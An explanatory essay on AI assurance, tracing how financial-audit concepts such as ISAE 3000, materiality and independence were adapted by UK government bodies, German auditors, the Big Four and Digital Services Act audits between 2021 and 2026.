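# AI assurance and its debt to financial audit

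## What accountants mean by assurance

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. A company may claim that its hiring software treats men and women alike, or that its chatbot refuses to help with weapons. The people who have to decide whether to rely on the claim usually cannot check it themselves, and the company gains if they believe it.

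Lenders and shareholders rely on company accounts drawn up by managers who want the loan or a higher share price. The usual remedy is an audit, in which an outside accountant tests the accounts against agreed accounting rules and reports to the people who will use them. Accountants have since applied this method to other subjects, and the UK government used the method's five-part structure as a model for AI assurance in a 2021 roadmap.

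Accountants call such work an assurance engagement, and an audit of accounts is one kind. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards. In December 2003 it approved ISAE 3000, which covers assurance on matters other than historical financial information. It began revising the standard in 2009 and approved the new text in September 2013, according to its staff's *Basis for Conclusions* (2013). When the IAASB (2013) announced the revised standard that December, it gave sustainability reports and statements about internal control as examples of what the standard covers. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), adopted the revision with small changes in *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2020). Sustainability now has its own standard, ISSA 5000, which applies to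 reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025).

### The five elements

The IAASB's framework, printed in its *2021 Handbook Volume 3*, lists five elements of an assurance engagement: three parties, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence, and a written report with a conclusion.

The responsible party answers for the thing under examination. The practitioner is the person or firm that does the work and signs the conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner writes the report for. The responsible party may be one of the users but cannot be the only one. The three parties can come from two organisations. *The five elements*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), includes the case of a board that wants assurance about operations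 its own managers run. Users are harder to identify when anybody can read the report. The practitioner may then write for the major stakeholders with significant common interests, which leaves out readers with unusual needs.

The subject matter can be almost anything that can be identified and measured consistently, such as a company's emissions, the capacity of a facility, an IT system or an organisation's compliance with the law. Accountants distinguish the subject matter from the information about it. For example, a company's emissions are the subject matter, and the greenhouse gas statement it publishes is the information about them. The practitioner tests the statement, and accountants call an error or omission in it a misstatement.

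Criteria are the benchmarks used for the measurement, and the choice of criteria can decide the result. In the FRC's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints it resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by the number of repeat purchases within three months. Suitable criteria are relevant to the users' decisions, complete enough to leave out nothing that would change those decisions, reliable enough for different practitioners to reach similar results, neutral, and understandable. Vague expectations do not qualify. Practitioners may presume that criteria set by law, or by a recognised expert body with an open procedure, are suitable if they meet the users' needs. A company may also write its own criteria, but the practitioner may then need to do more work to be satisfied that they will not mislead anyone. Users must always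 be able to see the criteria.

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rule of thumb, with exceptions, the IAASB treats evidence as more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the practitioner observes it directly instead of hearing it from staff, and if it is documented instead of recalled. Practitioners inspect records, watch processes, ask third parties for confirmation, redo calculations, rerun procedures, compare figures with what they would expect, and question staff. They also ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed everything relevant, though this confirmation is never enough by itself. If the subject is technical, the practitioner can bring in an expert but keeps sole responsibility for the conclusion.

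The practitioner gives the conclusion in a written report. Under the FRC's text, a practitioner may use a symbol, such as a badge on a website, only if a written report is readily available alongside it. The report deals only with material misstatements, meaning those that could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions, alone or added together. Materiality depends on the kind of misstatement as well as its size, so a small deliberate falsehood or a small breach of a legal limit can be material. If the practitioner finds a material misstatement that the company will not correct, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion (the information is right "except for" the matter described) or, when the problem affects the information as a whole, an adverse one. If the company withholds necessary evidence, the practitioner qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one, or resigns.

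### Checking, measuring and advising

In an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, such as the organisation itself, does the measuring, and the practitioner checks the result. Audits of accounts work this way. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring and reports the outcome. Many public-sector "value for money" audits are direct engagements.

The IAASB conceded in its *Proposed International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* (2011) that a practitioner in a direct engagement is not independent of the information, having created it. The practitioner is independent only of the thing measured and of the other parties. Some commenters on the draft doubted that this was enough, particularly when the practitioner also helps choose the criteria. The board tried for two years to write one standard for both direct and attestation engagements,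 found the drafts too hard to follow, and wrote the requirements for attestation only. Practitioners may adapt them for direct engagements. A company cannot turn a direct engagement into an attestation engagement by signing a statement that accepts responsibility for the practitioner's figures.

Advice differs from assurance in that a consultant works for the client's benefit, agrees the scope with the client and recommends what to do, and no outside user receives a conclusion. Accountants also offer a service between the two, called agreed-upon procedures. The client and the practitioner agree on a list of tests, and the practitioner reports what each one found, with no overall conclusion. In assurance work, the practitioner decides which tests are necessary and must add more if something looks wrong. To keep the difference clear, the IAASB says a report on non-assurance work should not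 misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review", or contain anything a reader could reasonably mistake for an assurance conclusion.

### Independence

A practitioner needs independence of mind, so that nothing bends the judgement, and independence in appearance, so that a reasonable and informed outsider would not suspect that something had. The ethics code for accountants, which a separate international board maintains, sorts the threats into five kinds:

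- Self-interest: the practitioner owns shares in the client, or a partner's career depends on keeping it.
- Self-review: the firm helped to build the thing it now examines.
- Advocacy: the firm has promoted the client's position to others.
- Familiarity: the same senior people have worked on the engagement for many years.
- Intimidation: the client is in a position to put pressure on the practitioner, for instance through a close business relationship.

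One arrangement can create several of these threats at once. The IAASB notes that selling consulting services to an audit client most often creates self-review, self-interest and advocacy threats. A former audit partner who takes a senior job at the client creates familiarity, self-interest and intimidation threats.

The practitioner has to identify each threat and judge whether it is acceptable. If it is not, the practitioner must end the situation that causes it, apply safeguards, or refuse the work. One safeguard is rotation, and the code requires key audit partners of listed companies and other public-interest entities to step aside after seven years. The responsible party can still hire and pay the practitioner, as is usual in attestation work. The profession manages that conflict with rules about fees rather than trying to abolish it. Practitioners who are not accountants may also use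 the standard, but according to ICAEW's *International framework*, their ethical rules must be at least as demanding as the accountants' own.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 allows two levels of assurance. They differ in how much work the practitioner does, how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains, and what the practitioner is willing to state in the report.

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
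|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the risks of material misstatement; examine the controls over the information | Identify areas where a material misstatement is likely; consider how the company prepared the information |
| Testing | Test controls wherever the practitioner relies on them; make detailed checks; seek more outside evidence | Examine fewer items; often rely more on questions to staff and on broad trends |
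| Remaining risk | Acceptably low | Higher, but acceptable in the circumstances |
| Conclusion | An opinion that the information is right in all material respects | A statement that nothing found gives reason to believe it is materially wrong |

Materiality is the same for reasonable and limited assurance, because it depends on what the users need to know. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A practitioner who cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable assurance conclusion may not switch to a limited one. Even in limited work, if something suggests that the information may be materially wrong, the practitioner must keep investigating until the doubt is settled, or else qualify the conclusion or give none.

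Limited assurance is harder to interpret than reasonable assurance because it covers everything from slightly more than trivial comfort to slightly less than reasonable assurance. A user learns little from the label and has to read the summary of work. During the revision, some respondents asked for plainer names, such as "high" and "moderate". The IAASB refused because, it said, neither it nor practitioners could state precise levels across such varied subjects. It had also heard that some users thought "nothing has come to our attention" was as strong as a reasonable assurance opinion, or even stronger. A limited assurance report must therefore carry a warning, and the model wording in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) describes the assurance as "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

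### Engagement risk

Engagement risk is the risk that the practitioner gives an inappropriate conclusion when the information is materially wrong. It has three main components. Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement before any controls come into play. Control risk is the chance that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the practitioner's procedures then miss it too. If each is a probability, given that the earlier safeguards have failed, they multiply:

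engagement risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

If inherent risk is 0.8, control risk is 0.5 and detection risk is 0.1, their product is 0.04. If the practitioner does less work and detection risk rises to 0.4, the product rises to 0.16. Detection risk is the only one the practitioner directly influences, so the practitioner compensates for a company's weak controls by testing more. With no working controls (a control risk of 1), detection risk would have to fall to 0.05 to keep the product at 0.04.

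These figures are only illustrations, since the standard sets no such numbers and contains no formula, and the FRC treats the components as matters of judgement that nobody can measure precisely. A user also wants to know how often clean reports are wrong, and that share is somewhat higher than the product. In the first case there is a 0.6 chance that the information was right and a 0.04 chance that it was wrong and the practitioner missed it. If the practitioner refuses a clean report whenever it finds a material misstatement, about 6% of clean reports are wrong (0.04 out of 0.64). In the second case the share is about 21%.

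### An example: a CV-screening system

Suppose a company sells software that screens CVs, and tells employers that over the past year the system selected candidates from group B at no less than 80% of the rate for group A. Its records show that the system selected 200 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 170 of the 1,000 in group B. The ratio of the two rates is 0.17 ÷ 0.20, or 0.85.

The company is the responsible party, an accountancy firm is the practitioner, and the employers are the intended users. The subject matter is the system's selections over the year. The criteria are the 80% threshold and the definitions it depends on, which set out what counts as a selection, who belongs to each group, and which applicants are counted. Because the company did the measuring, this is an attestation engagement. For evidence, the firm could inspect the system's logs, recalculate the ratio, rerun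 the same version of the software on stored CVs, ask employers to confirm how many candidates they received, and find out who can edit the logs.

Group B would need 160 selections for its rate to be 80% of group A's. If 10 of the 170 recorded selections never happened, the ratio is exactly 0.80 and the claim is still true, but if 11 never happened, leaving 159, the ratio is 0.795 and the claim is false. Eleven wrong entries among 2,000 applicants are therefore material, because they would reverse the answer that employers are relying on.

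Smaller errors can do the same in combination. Five false selections in group B leave the ratio at 0.825, and seven missing selections in group A leave it at about 0.82, but together they bring it down to 0.797. The firm therefore has to check group B's recorded selections for false entries and group A's recorded rejections for missing selections.

Suppose 11 of group B's 170 entries are false. If the firm picks 31 of the 170 at random and traces each to its CV, the chance that it picks none of the false ones is about 10%. If it picks 13, the chance is about 40%. These are roughly the two detection risks used above. Finding a single false entry would not disprove the claim, but with a margin of only 10 selections, the firm should then check more entries.

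The wording of the claim matters as much as the testing. The firm can check a claim about last year's 2,000 applicants by counting. The same data give much weaker support for a claim about how the system treats applicants in general, because a standard 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from about 0.71 to 1.02 and so includes values well below the threshold. The firm would be wise to accept only the claim about last year's applicants. Its conclusion would still cover only that year, since practitioners give no conclusion on whether a process will keep working as before.

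If the evidence supports the claim, the firm would give its opinion in a reasonable assurance report that the company's statement about the 80% threshold is, in all material respects, fairly stated for that year. In a limited assurance report, the firm would describe its work and say that nothing in it had led the firm to believe that the statement was not fairly stated. If the firm found the 11 false entries and the company refused to withdraw the claim, the firm would probably reach an adverse conclusion at either level.

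## How the UK government applied the accountants' model to AI, 2021 to 2026

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on the use of data and AI, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* on 8 December 2021, with an extended version that gives more of the reasoning. The CDEI wanted the UK to have, within five years, an industry of firms that would check AI systems for the people who build, buy and use them. Its motive was partly economic. Organisations that cannot tell whether a system works are slow to adopt it, and the CDEI thought the checking could itself become a business worth billions of pounds.

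In the extended version, the CDEI wrote that assurance as a service "draws originally from the accounting profession" and has since spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. It thought accountancy set out the requirements most clearly, though other fields had very similar ones. Accountancy is less prominent in the short version, which lists financial reporting alongside product safety, quality management and cyber security.

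### Justified trust and the five elements

The CDEI called its goal "justified trust", meaning that people's reliance on a system (trust) matches how far the system deserves it (trustworthiness). An employer who relies on CV-screening software that rejects good candidates has misplaced trust, while one who refuses software that works well loses its benefits through what the CDEI called unjustified mistrust. Assurance should therefore lower confidence in bad systems as well as raise it in good ones. This requires evaluating the system reliably (the "information problem") and explaining the result at a level the reader can follow (the "communication problem").

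The CDEI adopted the accountants' five elements as the structure for this work and kept their definitions almost unchanged. It renamed the intended user the "assurance user" and listed the fifth element as a conclusion, without requiring a written report.

The CDEI left out materiality, engagement risk and the two levels of assurance, which accountants use to decide how much to test and to tell readers how far to rely on the result. It also relaxed the requirement for independence. It said the evidence "often" comes through an independent third party and allowed a company to assess itself, although it expected self-assessment to be too weak in many cases because of the company's business interests.

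The CDEI was stricter about criteria than accountants are, since they allow a company to write its own. It thought that where people disagree, for example about what counts as fair, the criteria should be the user's own or at least ones the user has agreed to.

### Methods from other fields

The structure of an engagement came from accountancy, but most of the methods came from elsewhere. The CDEI arranged them on a spectrum from those that depend on judgement to those that depend on measurement or proof.

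| Technique | What the assessor does | Example in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates effects on people, rights or the environment | A Canadian government questionnaire with 48 questions on risk and 33 on mitigation |
| Impact evaluation | Looks for such effects after launch | A Council of Europe assessment of AI and human rights |
| Risk assessment | Looks for risks to the organisation itself, such as reputational damage | A platform from the company Holistic AI |
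| Bias audit | Examines inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Etiq AI's software for insurers and lenders |
| Compliance audit | Compares conduct with laws or internal rules | Audit rules from the non-profit ForHumanity, each with a yes-or-no answer |
| Certification | Attests that a product, person or organisation met a standard | A scheme based on the OECD's principles for AI |
| Conformity assessment | Checks a product against requirements before sale | The UK medicines regulator's work on medical software |
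| Performance testing | Measures a system against set benchmarks | Fiddler's monitoring software |
| Formal verification | Proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement | Imandra's automated reasoning software |

Compliance audit is the closest of these to an accountant's usual work. Conformity assessment belongs to product safety, while performance testing and formal verification belong to engineering and computer science.

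The accountants' structure fits the measurable end of this spectrum best. No practitioner can gather sufficient evidence that a system will never harm society. The CDEI instead proposed assurance about the process, in which the practitioner checks that the developer carried out a proper impact assessment and acted on it. Inspectors for early sustainability certification similarly looked at farming practices because these were easier to observe than environmental effects. Accountants do something comparable when they test a company's controls.

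The CDEI wanted checks on outcomes as well as processes, because a sound process can still produce a bad system. But tests of outcomes show only whether a system meets its requirements. According to the CDEI, most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than from errors in coding or testing.

### Assurance in engineering

In *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), the UK government made a broader historical claim than the CDEI had, writing that the term "assurance" originally derived from accountancy. Engineers, however, have their own tradition of assurance. In its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, the US Department of Defense (1985) set security criteria for computer systems and methods for evaluating systems against them. The standard has control objectives for security policy, accountability and assurance, and came out 18 years before the IAASB approved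 ISAE 3000. This does not prove that engineers used the word first, since auditing is much older than computing.

Safety engineers use a different method, the assurance case. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), defines it in *Annexe 5* of its guidance as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that gives confidence that an AI system will have particular qualities. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, took the method from safety-critical fields such as aviation and extended it to ethical claims about AI, as Computer Weekly reported in an article on the CDEI's collection of case studies.

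An assurance case gives readers the whole argument, so they can look for weak steps, whereas an accountant's report gives them a conclusion and a summary of the work. An assurance case also covers how the system will behave in use, which an accountant's conclusion does not. But the ICO's definition does not require an independent person to judge the argument, so a developer could write a persuasive case for its own product.

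Some AI researchers also define assurance in engineering terms. *Overview and commentary of the CDEI's extended roadmap* (Barrance, Kazim and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition that covers validity, verification and explainability at every stage of development and does not mention an outside practitioner. Its authors work at Holistic AI, one of the companies the CDEI used as an example. The CDEI's statement about assurance *as a service* is therefore better supported than the government's later statement about the word "assurance".

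### The supply chain and the people at the end of it

An AI product usually involves more parties than a set of accounts does. The CDEI distinguished four groups: developers, executives who buy and deploy systems, frontline users, and affected individuals. In the CV-screening example, these would be the software company, the employer's managers, its recruiters and the job applicants.

The CDEI listed all four groups as assurance users, but gave all except the applicants the further task of showing others that the system is trustworthy. An employer is therefore a user when it reads a report on the software, and something like a responsible party when it has to justify the software to applicants. Some products pass through several business customers before they reach the public, which adds more links to the chain of assurance.

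It can become unclear who is responsible for an AI system. The CDEI observed that developers may say they only supply a tool, which executives must use correctly, while executives may say the developer must make it work. The CDEI thought both might be responsible and that both needed more guidance. The problem is common because most organisations buy AI rather than build it, as the trade association techUK pointed out in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

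The groups may also need answers to different questions. Suppose one employer received 100 of the 1,000 applications from each group in the earlier example, and the software selected 20 people from group A and 12 from group B. The ratio at this employer is 0.60. At all the other employers combined it is about 0.88, so the overall ratio is still 0.85 and the software company's claim is true. A practitioner could correctly give that claim a clean opinion, but an applicant to this employer would learn very little from it. Somebody would have to examine the employer's own use of the software, with the employer as the responsible party. Even then, the result would be uncertain because there were so few selections.

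Applicants may never see a report on either claim. The CDEI wrote that affected people need to understand enough about the use of AI to exercise their rights, but it did not propose giving them the practitioner's conclusion. It expected frontline users to tell affected people that the system complied with the rules, and journalists and activists to keep them informed. It also recognised that developers and frontline users might offer explanations that soothe people without telling them anything useful. The accountants' approach of writing for major stakeholders with common interests does not solve this, because the employer wants to fill posts cheaply and the applicant wants fair treatment.

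### The CDEI's warnings

The CDEI expected practitioners to have trouble getting access to models and datasets, since companies would worry about exposing their trade secrets. Privacy could also be an obstacle, because testing for bias may require data on characteristics such as ethnicity or disability, while good privacy practice is to collect as little data as possible.

It also warned against false certainty. If an assessor promised that a system would have no harmful effects on society, people might stop taking precautions against unforeseen harms. A certificate issued without an agreed standard could have a similar effect. The accountants' two levels of assurance, which the CDEI had not adopted, are a partial remedy.

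Established forms of assurance also fail. The CDEI gave two examples, neither of them a failed audit of accounts. Volkswagen programmed its cars to show false emissions figures during testing, so repeating the test would only have produced more false figures. In the second example, the assessors themselves were wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest rating to securities backed by mortgages, ignoring the risk that many of the loans would go bad together. The CDEI concluded that such failures call for continuing scrutiny and that no "set-and-forget" testing regime can prevent them.

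### Plans for a profession

Customers need some way to tell a good assessor from a bad one. The CDEI noted that in accountancy, a professional body such as ICAEW can both accredit audit firms and qualify individual auditors. It planned pilots with ICAEW, BCS (the Chartered Institute for IT) and the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the organisations that issue certificates. It also planned a forum that would include all three and the FRC. But it judged that no existing model of a profession "wholly" translated to AI assurance, because the work needs data scientists, auditors and risk specialists together. It thought it was too early to choose a model and suggested accrediting narrow services first, such as individual certification schemes.

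By 2024, the UK government had replaced the five elements with three verbs: measure, evaluate and communicate. It kept the accountants' distinction between assurance and advice, writing that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", but its example of a bias audit mixes the two. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the client's staff, finds that a recruitment system favours people from a certain area, makes recommendations and then helps the developers carry them out. An accountant would call much of this consulting, and would see a self-review threat if the same firm later gave a conclusion on the repaired system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also combines assurance with advice, since its report template includes recommendations for improving the system.

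The government returned to the idea of a profession in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which came out in September 2025 from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The roadmap counted more than 524 companies in the UK market but said the quality of their services was unclear. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, had described the field as fragmented and its efforts as largely ad hoc, much as the CDEI had found it in 2021.

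DSIT compared three ways to raise quality. Certifying the processes that assessors use would be slow and expensive, and might wrongly suggest that there was agreement about good methods. Accrediting firms would have limited effect while there were few standards to accredit them against. DSIT preferred to certify or register individual practitioners, though it thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It suggested starting with AI auditors, because auditing was relatively mature.

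Accountancy relies heavily on individual qualifications, but DSIT took its example from the UK Cyber Security Council, and its roadmap does not mention accountancy, ICAEW or ISAE 3000. In ICAEW's response, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), its head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, said that practitioners can apply ISAE 3000 to AI, but that whether it is sufficient is open to debate.

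DSIT also addressed the CDEI's warning about access. It listed what practitioners may need: the system's intended limits, its inputs and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, records of monitoring and changes, and governance documents. Some services need full access to the system's inner workings, while others need only the documents. One possible solution is a secure environment where an assessor can test a model without the developer handing it over, and DSIT cited a pilot by the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

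In June 2026 the government launched the consortium that DSIT had promised, with BCS leading it for an initial year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members as UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. No accountancy body is among them, although BCS does not name the consortium's observers, and the vice-chair, BCS chief executive Sharron Gunn, is a chartered accountant. In their statements, the Chartered Quality Institute wants to base AI assurance methods on quality management, and the National Physical Laboratory wants to base them on the science of measurement.

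The consortium's tasks for the year include a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information practitioners need. BCS says practitioners will probably show that they follow the code through a professional register. In September 2026 techUK's *One year on* said this work was under way, but that there was still no agreed competency framework or professional body. By then the government had decided to break up DSIT. Its July fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office but does not say who takes over the assurance programme.

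The most recognisable elements kept from accountancy are the independent practitioner, agreed standards to measure against, access to evidence, and a code of ethics, which covers independence in the consortium's plan. BCS still explains AI assurance by comparing it to a financial auditor independently verifying a company's accounts. The CDEI left out levels of assurance and materiality in 2021, and neither has been added since. The written conclusion is now optional, because the UK government's 2024 guidance also allows a company to communicate results through a dashboard.

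The outside reader has also become less prominent. In 2021 the "assurance user" was the person who had to decide whether to trust the system, but when the UK government wrote in 2025 of "firms using assurance services", it meant the companies being examined.

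## What accountancy bodies and firms offer for AI systems

The Institut der Wirtschaftsprüfer (IDW), the professional body for German auditors, issued a standard for AI systems, IDW PS 861, in March 2023, two and a half years before the UK government published its roadmap for the profession. Betriebs-Berater (2023), a German trade journal, noted that AI systems are typically one-offs, shaped by how people build, train and use them. Judging the reliability of AI matters more as AI becomes more important to companies.

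### Germany's auditing standard

Reports under PS 861 are based on ISAE 3000, according to *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), a short guide from the German accountancy firm Rödl & Partner. The company describes its AI system, and its legal representatives (in German law, the managing directors or board) provide an accompanying explanation. The auditor examines the description against criteria such as ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The process is similar to an audit of accounts. The auditor's conclusion cannot cover uses of the system that the description leaves out.

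The standard divides an AI system into five components. Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) sets out what a company should have in place for each.

| Component | What the company should have |
|---|---|
| Governance, compliance and monitoring | An AI strategy, named responsibilities, a process for correcting weaknesses, and signals that tell staff when to intervene |
| Data | Rules for choosing sources, judging their suitability and recording changes |
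| Algorithms and models | Traceable decisions, enough accuracy for the use, and tests and approval for manual changes during learning |
| Application | Procedures that let only authorised and verified versions run, with monitoring of stability and response times |
| IT infrastructure | Access controls, protection against malware, physical security and backups |

Most of these are procedures, which an auditor can check by reading approvals and logs. Accuracy is harder to check because what counts as accurate enough depends on the use, so someone has to express the claim as a figure before an auditor can test it.

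Another German body, the Federal Office for Information Security, may supply more of the criteria. In July 2026 the government agency published a draft set of criteria and an audit method called A5, and took comments until the end of August, according to usd AG's *A5* (2026). ISAE 3000 lets auditors presume that such criteria are suitable, so a finished A5 could save them some of the work of justifying a company's own criteria.

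### The case for accountants, and the disputes

Accountants argue that they have already built most of the necessary institutions. Mark Cankett, who leads Deloitte's work on AI assurance, made this argument at ICAEW's first AI Assurance Conference in May 2025. According to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), he said finance had spent over 200 years developing a consistent approach, and that AI assurance could reuse much of the profession's work on quality control, ethics and independence. He accepted that users' needs are much clearer in finance than in AI. Cankett has a commercial interest in the argument. He also chairs ICAEW's working group on AI assurance, and the programme for ICAEW's July 2026 *AI Assurance Conference* lists Deloitte as the partner.

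The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart made a similar case in a joint report. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, they complained that people use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many different services, including some from consultancies or internal teams that may not follow the accountants' standards. Their definition is essentially that of an assurance engagement, and it includes materiality, which the UK government left out.

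Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, says in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* that she avoids the term "AI audit" because readers may think it means using AI to audit accounts. She prefers "assurance over AI", but Caseware calls its own document an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places.

The joint report also identified a shortage of suitable criteria. If nobody has agreed what "fair" or "explainable" means, readers will interpret the conclusion differently. The two bodies suggested that the company under examination, or whoever hires the practitioner, could select the criteria. This is weaker than the CDEI's position that users should at least agree to disputed criteria. Supkis Cheek describes a stage of "scope negotiation", in which the vendor first works out which risks it is trying to guard against. A vendor could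 easily leave out a risk that matters more to others than to itself.

The British debate has been more about who is qualified. ICAEW's *The necessary foundations for good AI assurance* (2023) reports on a roundtable that year where participants disagreed about whether AI assurance needs general or sector-specific accreditation, but leaned towards a general certificate, with sector knowledge coming through experience. They did not settle whether existing professional bodies should adapt their qualifications or build new ones. One partner at a large firm warned that too many routes to qualification would leave employers unable to compare them, as had happened in cyber security. In 2025 Dan Howl of BCS raised the possibility of a "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance". The July 2026 programme still had a session on whether regulation or the market should lead, and on certification versus registration.

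One difficulty is that AI assurance requires several kinds of expertise. In ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* (2025), the governance researcher Cari Miller distinguishes examining an organisation's policies from studying a system's accuracy statistically, which needs a data scientist. Gareth James, a partner at EY, thinks that people who assure AI should also have helped to build AI systems. EY gives staff this experience on its internal systems, so they do not have to get it on a client's system that they might later examine. An accountant who brings in a data scientist is still responsible for the conclusion, so they must understand the data scientist's work well enough to judge it.

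Users may also expect too much of assurance. Members of the 2023 roundtable described an "expectation gap" between what consumers think assurance means and what it provides. A risk-advisory partner said that nobody was then assuring an AI system across its whole life. The number of systems was already a problem. One software company had 64 algorithms in its audit programme and expected any increase to become unmanageable. Banks were using thousands of models and giving extra tests to those with a large effect on profit or cash. Choosing models this way makes sense for a bank's shareholders, but it could miss a model that treats customers unfairly at little cost to the bank.

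### What the Big Four sell

The four largest accountancy firms, known as the Big Four, are Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC told the Financial Times that they were preparing AI assurance services. *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products* (Kissin, 2025) compared the opportunity to the income the firms had gained from checking environmental and social reports. The market had no common standard, and some of the "assurance" on sale was light-touch advice.

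PwC UK (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" that July and distinguished most clearly between the types of work. Its formal assurance covers a client's "relevant controls" around AI systems and follows professional standards such as the IAASB's. PwC lists governance advice separately, along with testing for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness. Fairness, which a job applicant would most want to know about, therefore falls under testing rather than formal assurance.

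Deloitte expanded its "AI Controls and Assurance" services in August 2026. Umesh (2026), in *Deloitte rolls out new AI controls and assurance offering for enterprise use*, reports that the services combine advice and assurance. Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's US assurance business, said the firm assesses what a client's AI "actually does" and also develops governance for it. An accountant would normally treat developing governance as consulting.

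EY and KPMG have addressed AI through an existing American product, the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. For this report, an accountant examines the controls of a company that provides services to others, such as a cloud host, so that its customers need not each send their own auditors. SOC 2 covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to the Journal of Accountancy, EY has been updating its SOC reports and developing attestation services that cover an AI system from development to retirement. EY also sells a service called *Know Your AI* (2023), which it presents in terms of evidence, controls and human oversight. *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, October 2026) promoted independent assurance to EY's clients, alongside controls and board oversight. KPMG in the US has offered training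 on when a company's use of AI becomes relevant to a SOC examination.

The AICPA is revising the SOC 2 criteria and opened a consultation on them in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). KPMG expects the new version to cover emerging technologies such as AI. In the same month, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents (software that carries out tasks by itself). It pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certificate that involves technical testing. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to the Journal of Accountancy, the joint certification is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

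It is hard to tell how many formal assurance reports firms have issued on AI systems. When PwC launched its service, it named no client and pointed to no published report. Companies usually give SOC 2 reports only to customers and others who need them, so the public would not see most of the work. Certificates are more visible. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, announced in May that its agents had obtained AIUC-1 certification after an assessment by Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor. The certificate covers data protection, operational boundaries, resistance to attack and prevention of errors, but it is not an assurance report in the accountants' sense.

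### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The best public evidence of how accountants handle algorithmic systems comes from audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to assess whether they comply with the law. The European Commission requires these audits to provide reasonable assurance. The first 19 platforms and search engines published their reports in late 2024. The auditors assessed them against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*.

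Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reports that KPMG, Deloitte and EY did almost all of the first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The exceptions were X, which used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which used Holistic AI. KPMG found that the other 17 reports followed ISAE 3000, but that it was unclear which standard supported the conclusions on X and Wikipedia. X's 2025 auditor, the accountancy firm BDO (2025), used ISAE 3000 and sought reasonable assurance that X had complied with the applicable parts of the DSA during the audit period.

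EY's first audit of Facebook was a reasonable assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, covering Facebook's compliance with its DSA obligations. Tech Policy Press highlights EY's description of how Facebook's internal processes kept it from targeting ads by sensitive characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. KPMG's comparison shows that only Wikipedia's report had no negative conclusions, so EY also found failures in other areas.

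*From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024) counted negative overall verdicts for 18 of the 19 platforms. According to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), 11% of the opinions on individual obligations were negative in the first year and 6% in the second, while the positive share rose from 72% to 79%. These figures are compatible if one negative opinion is enough to make the overall verdict negative. If a platform received 50 opinions, each with an independent 11% chance of being negative, it would avoid a negative overall verdict only about 0.3% of the time. At 6%, it would do so about 5% of the time. The opinions on each obligation are therefore more informative than the overall verdict.

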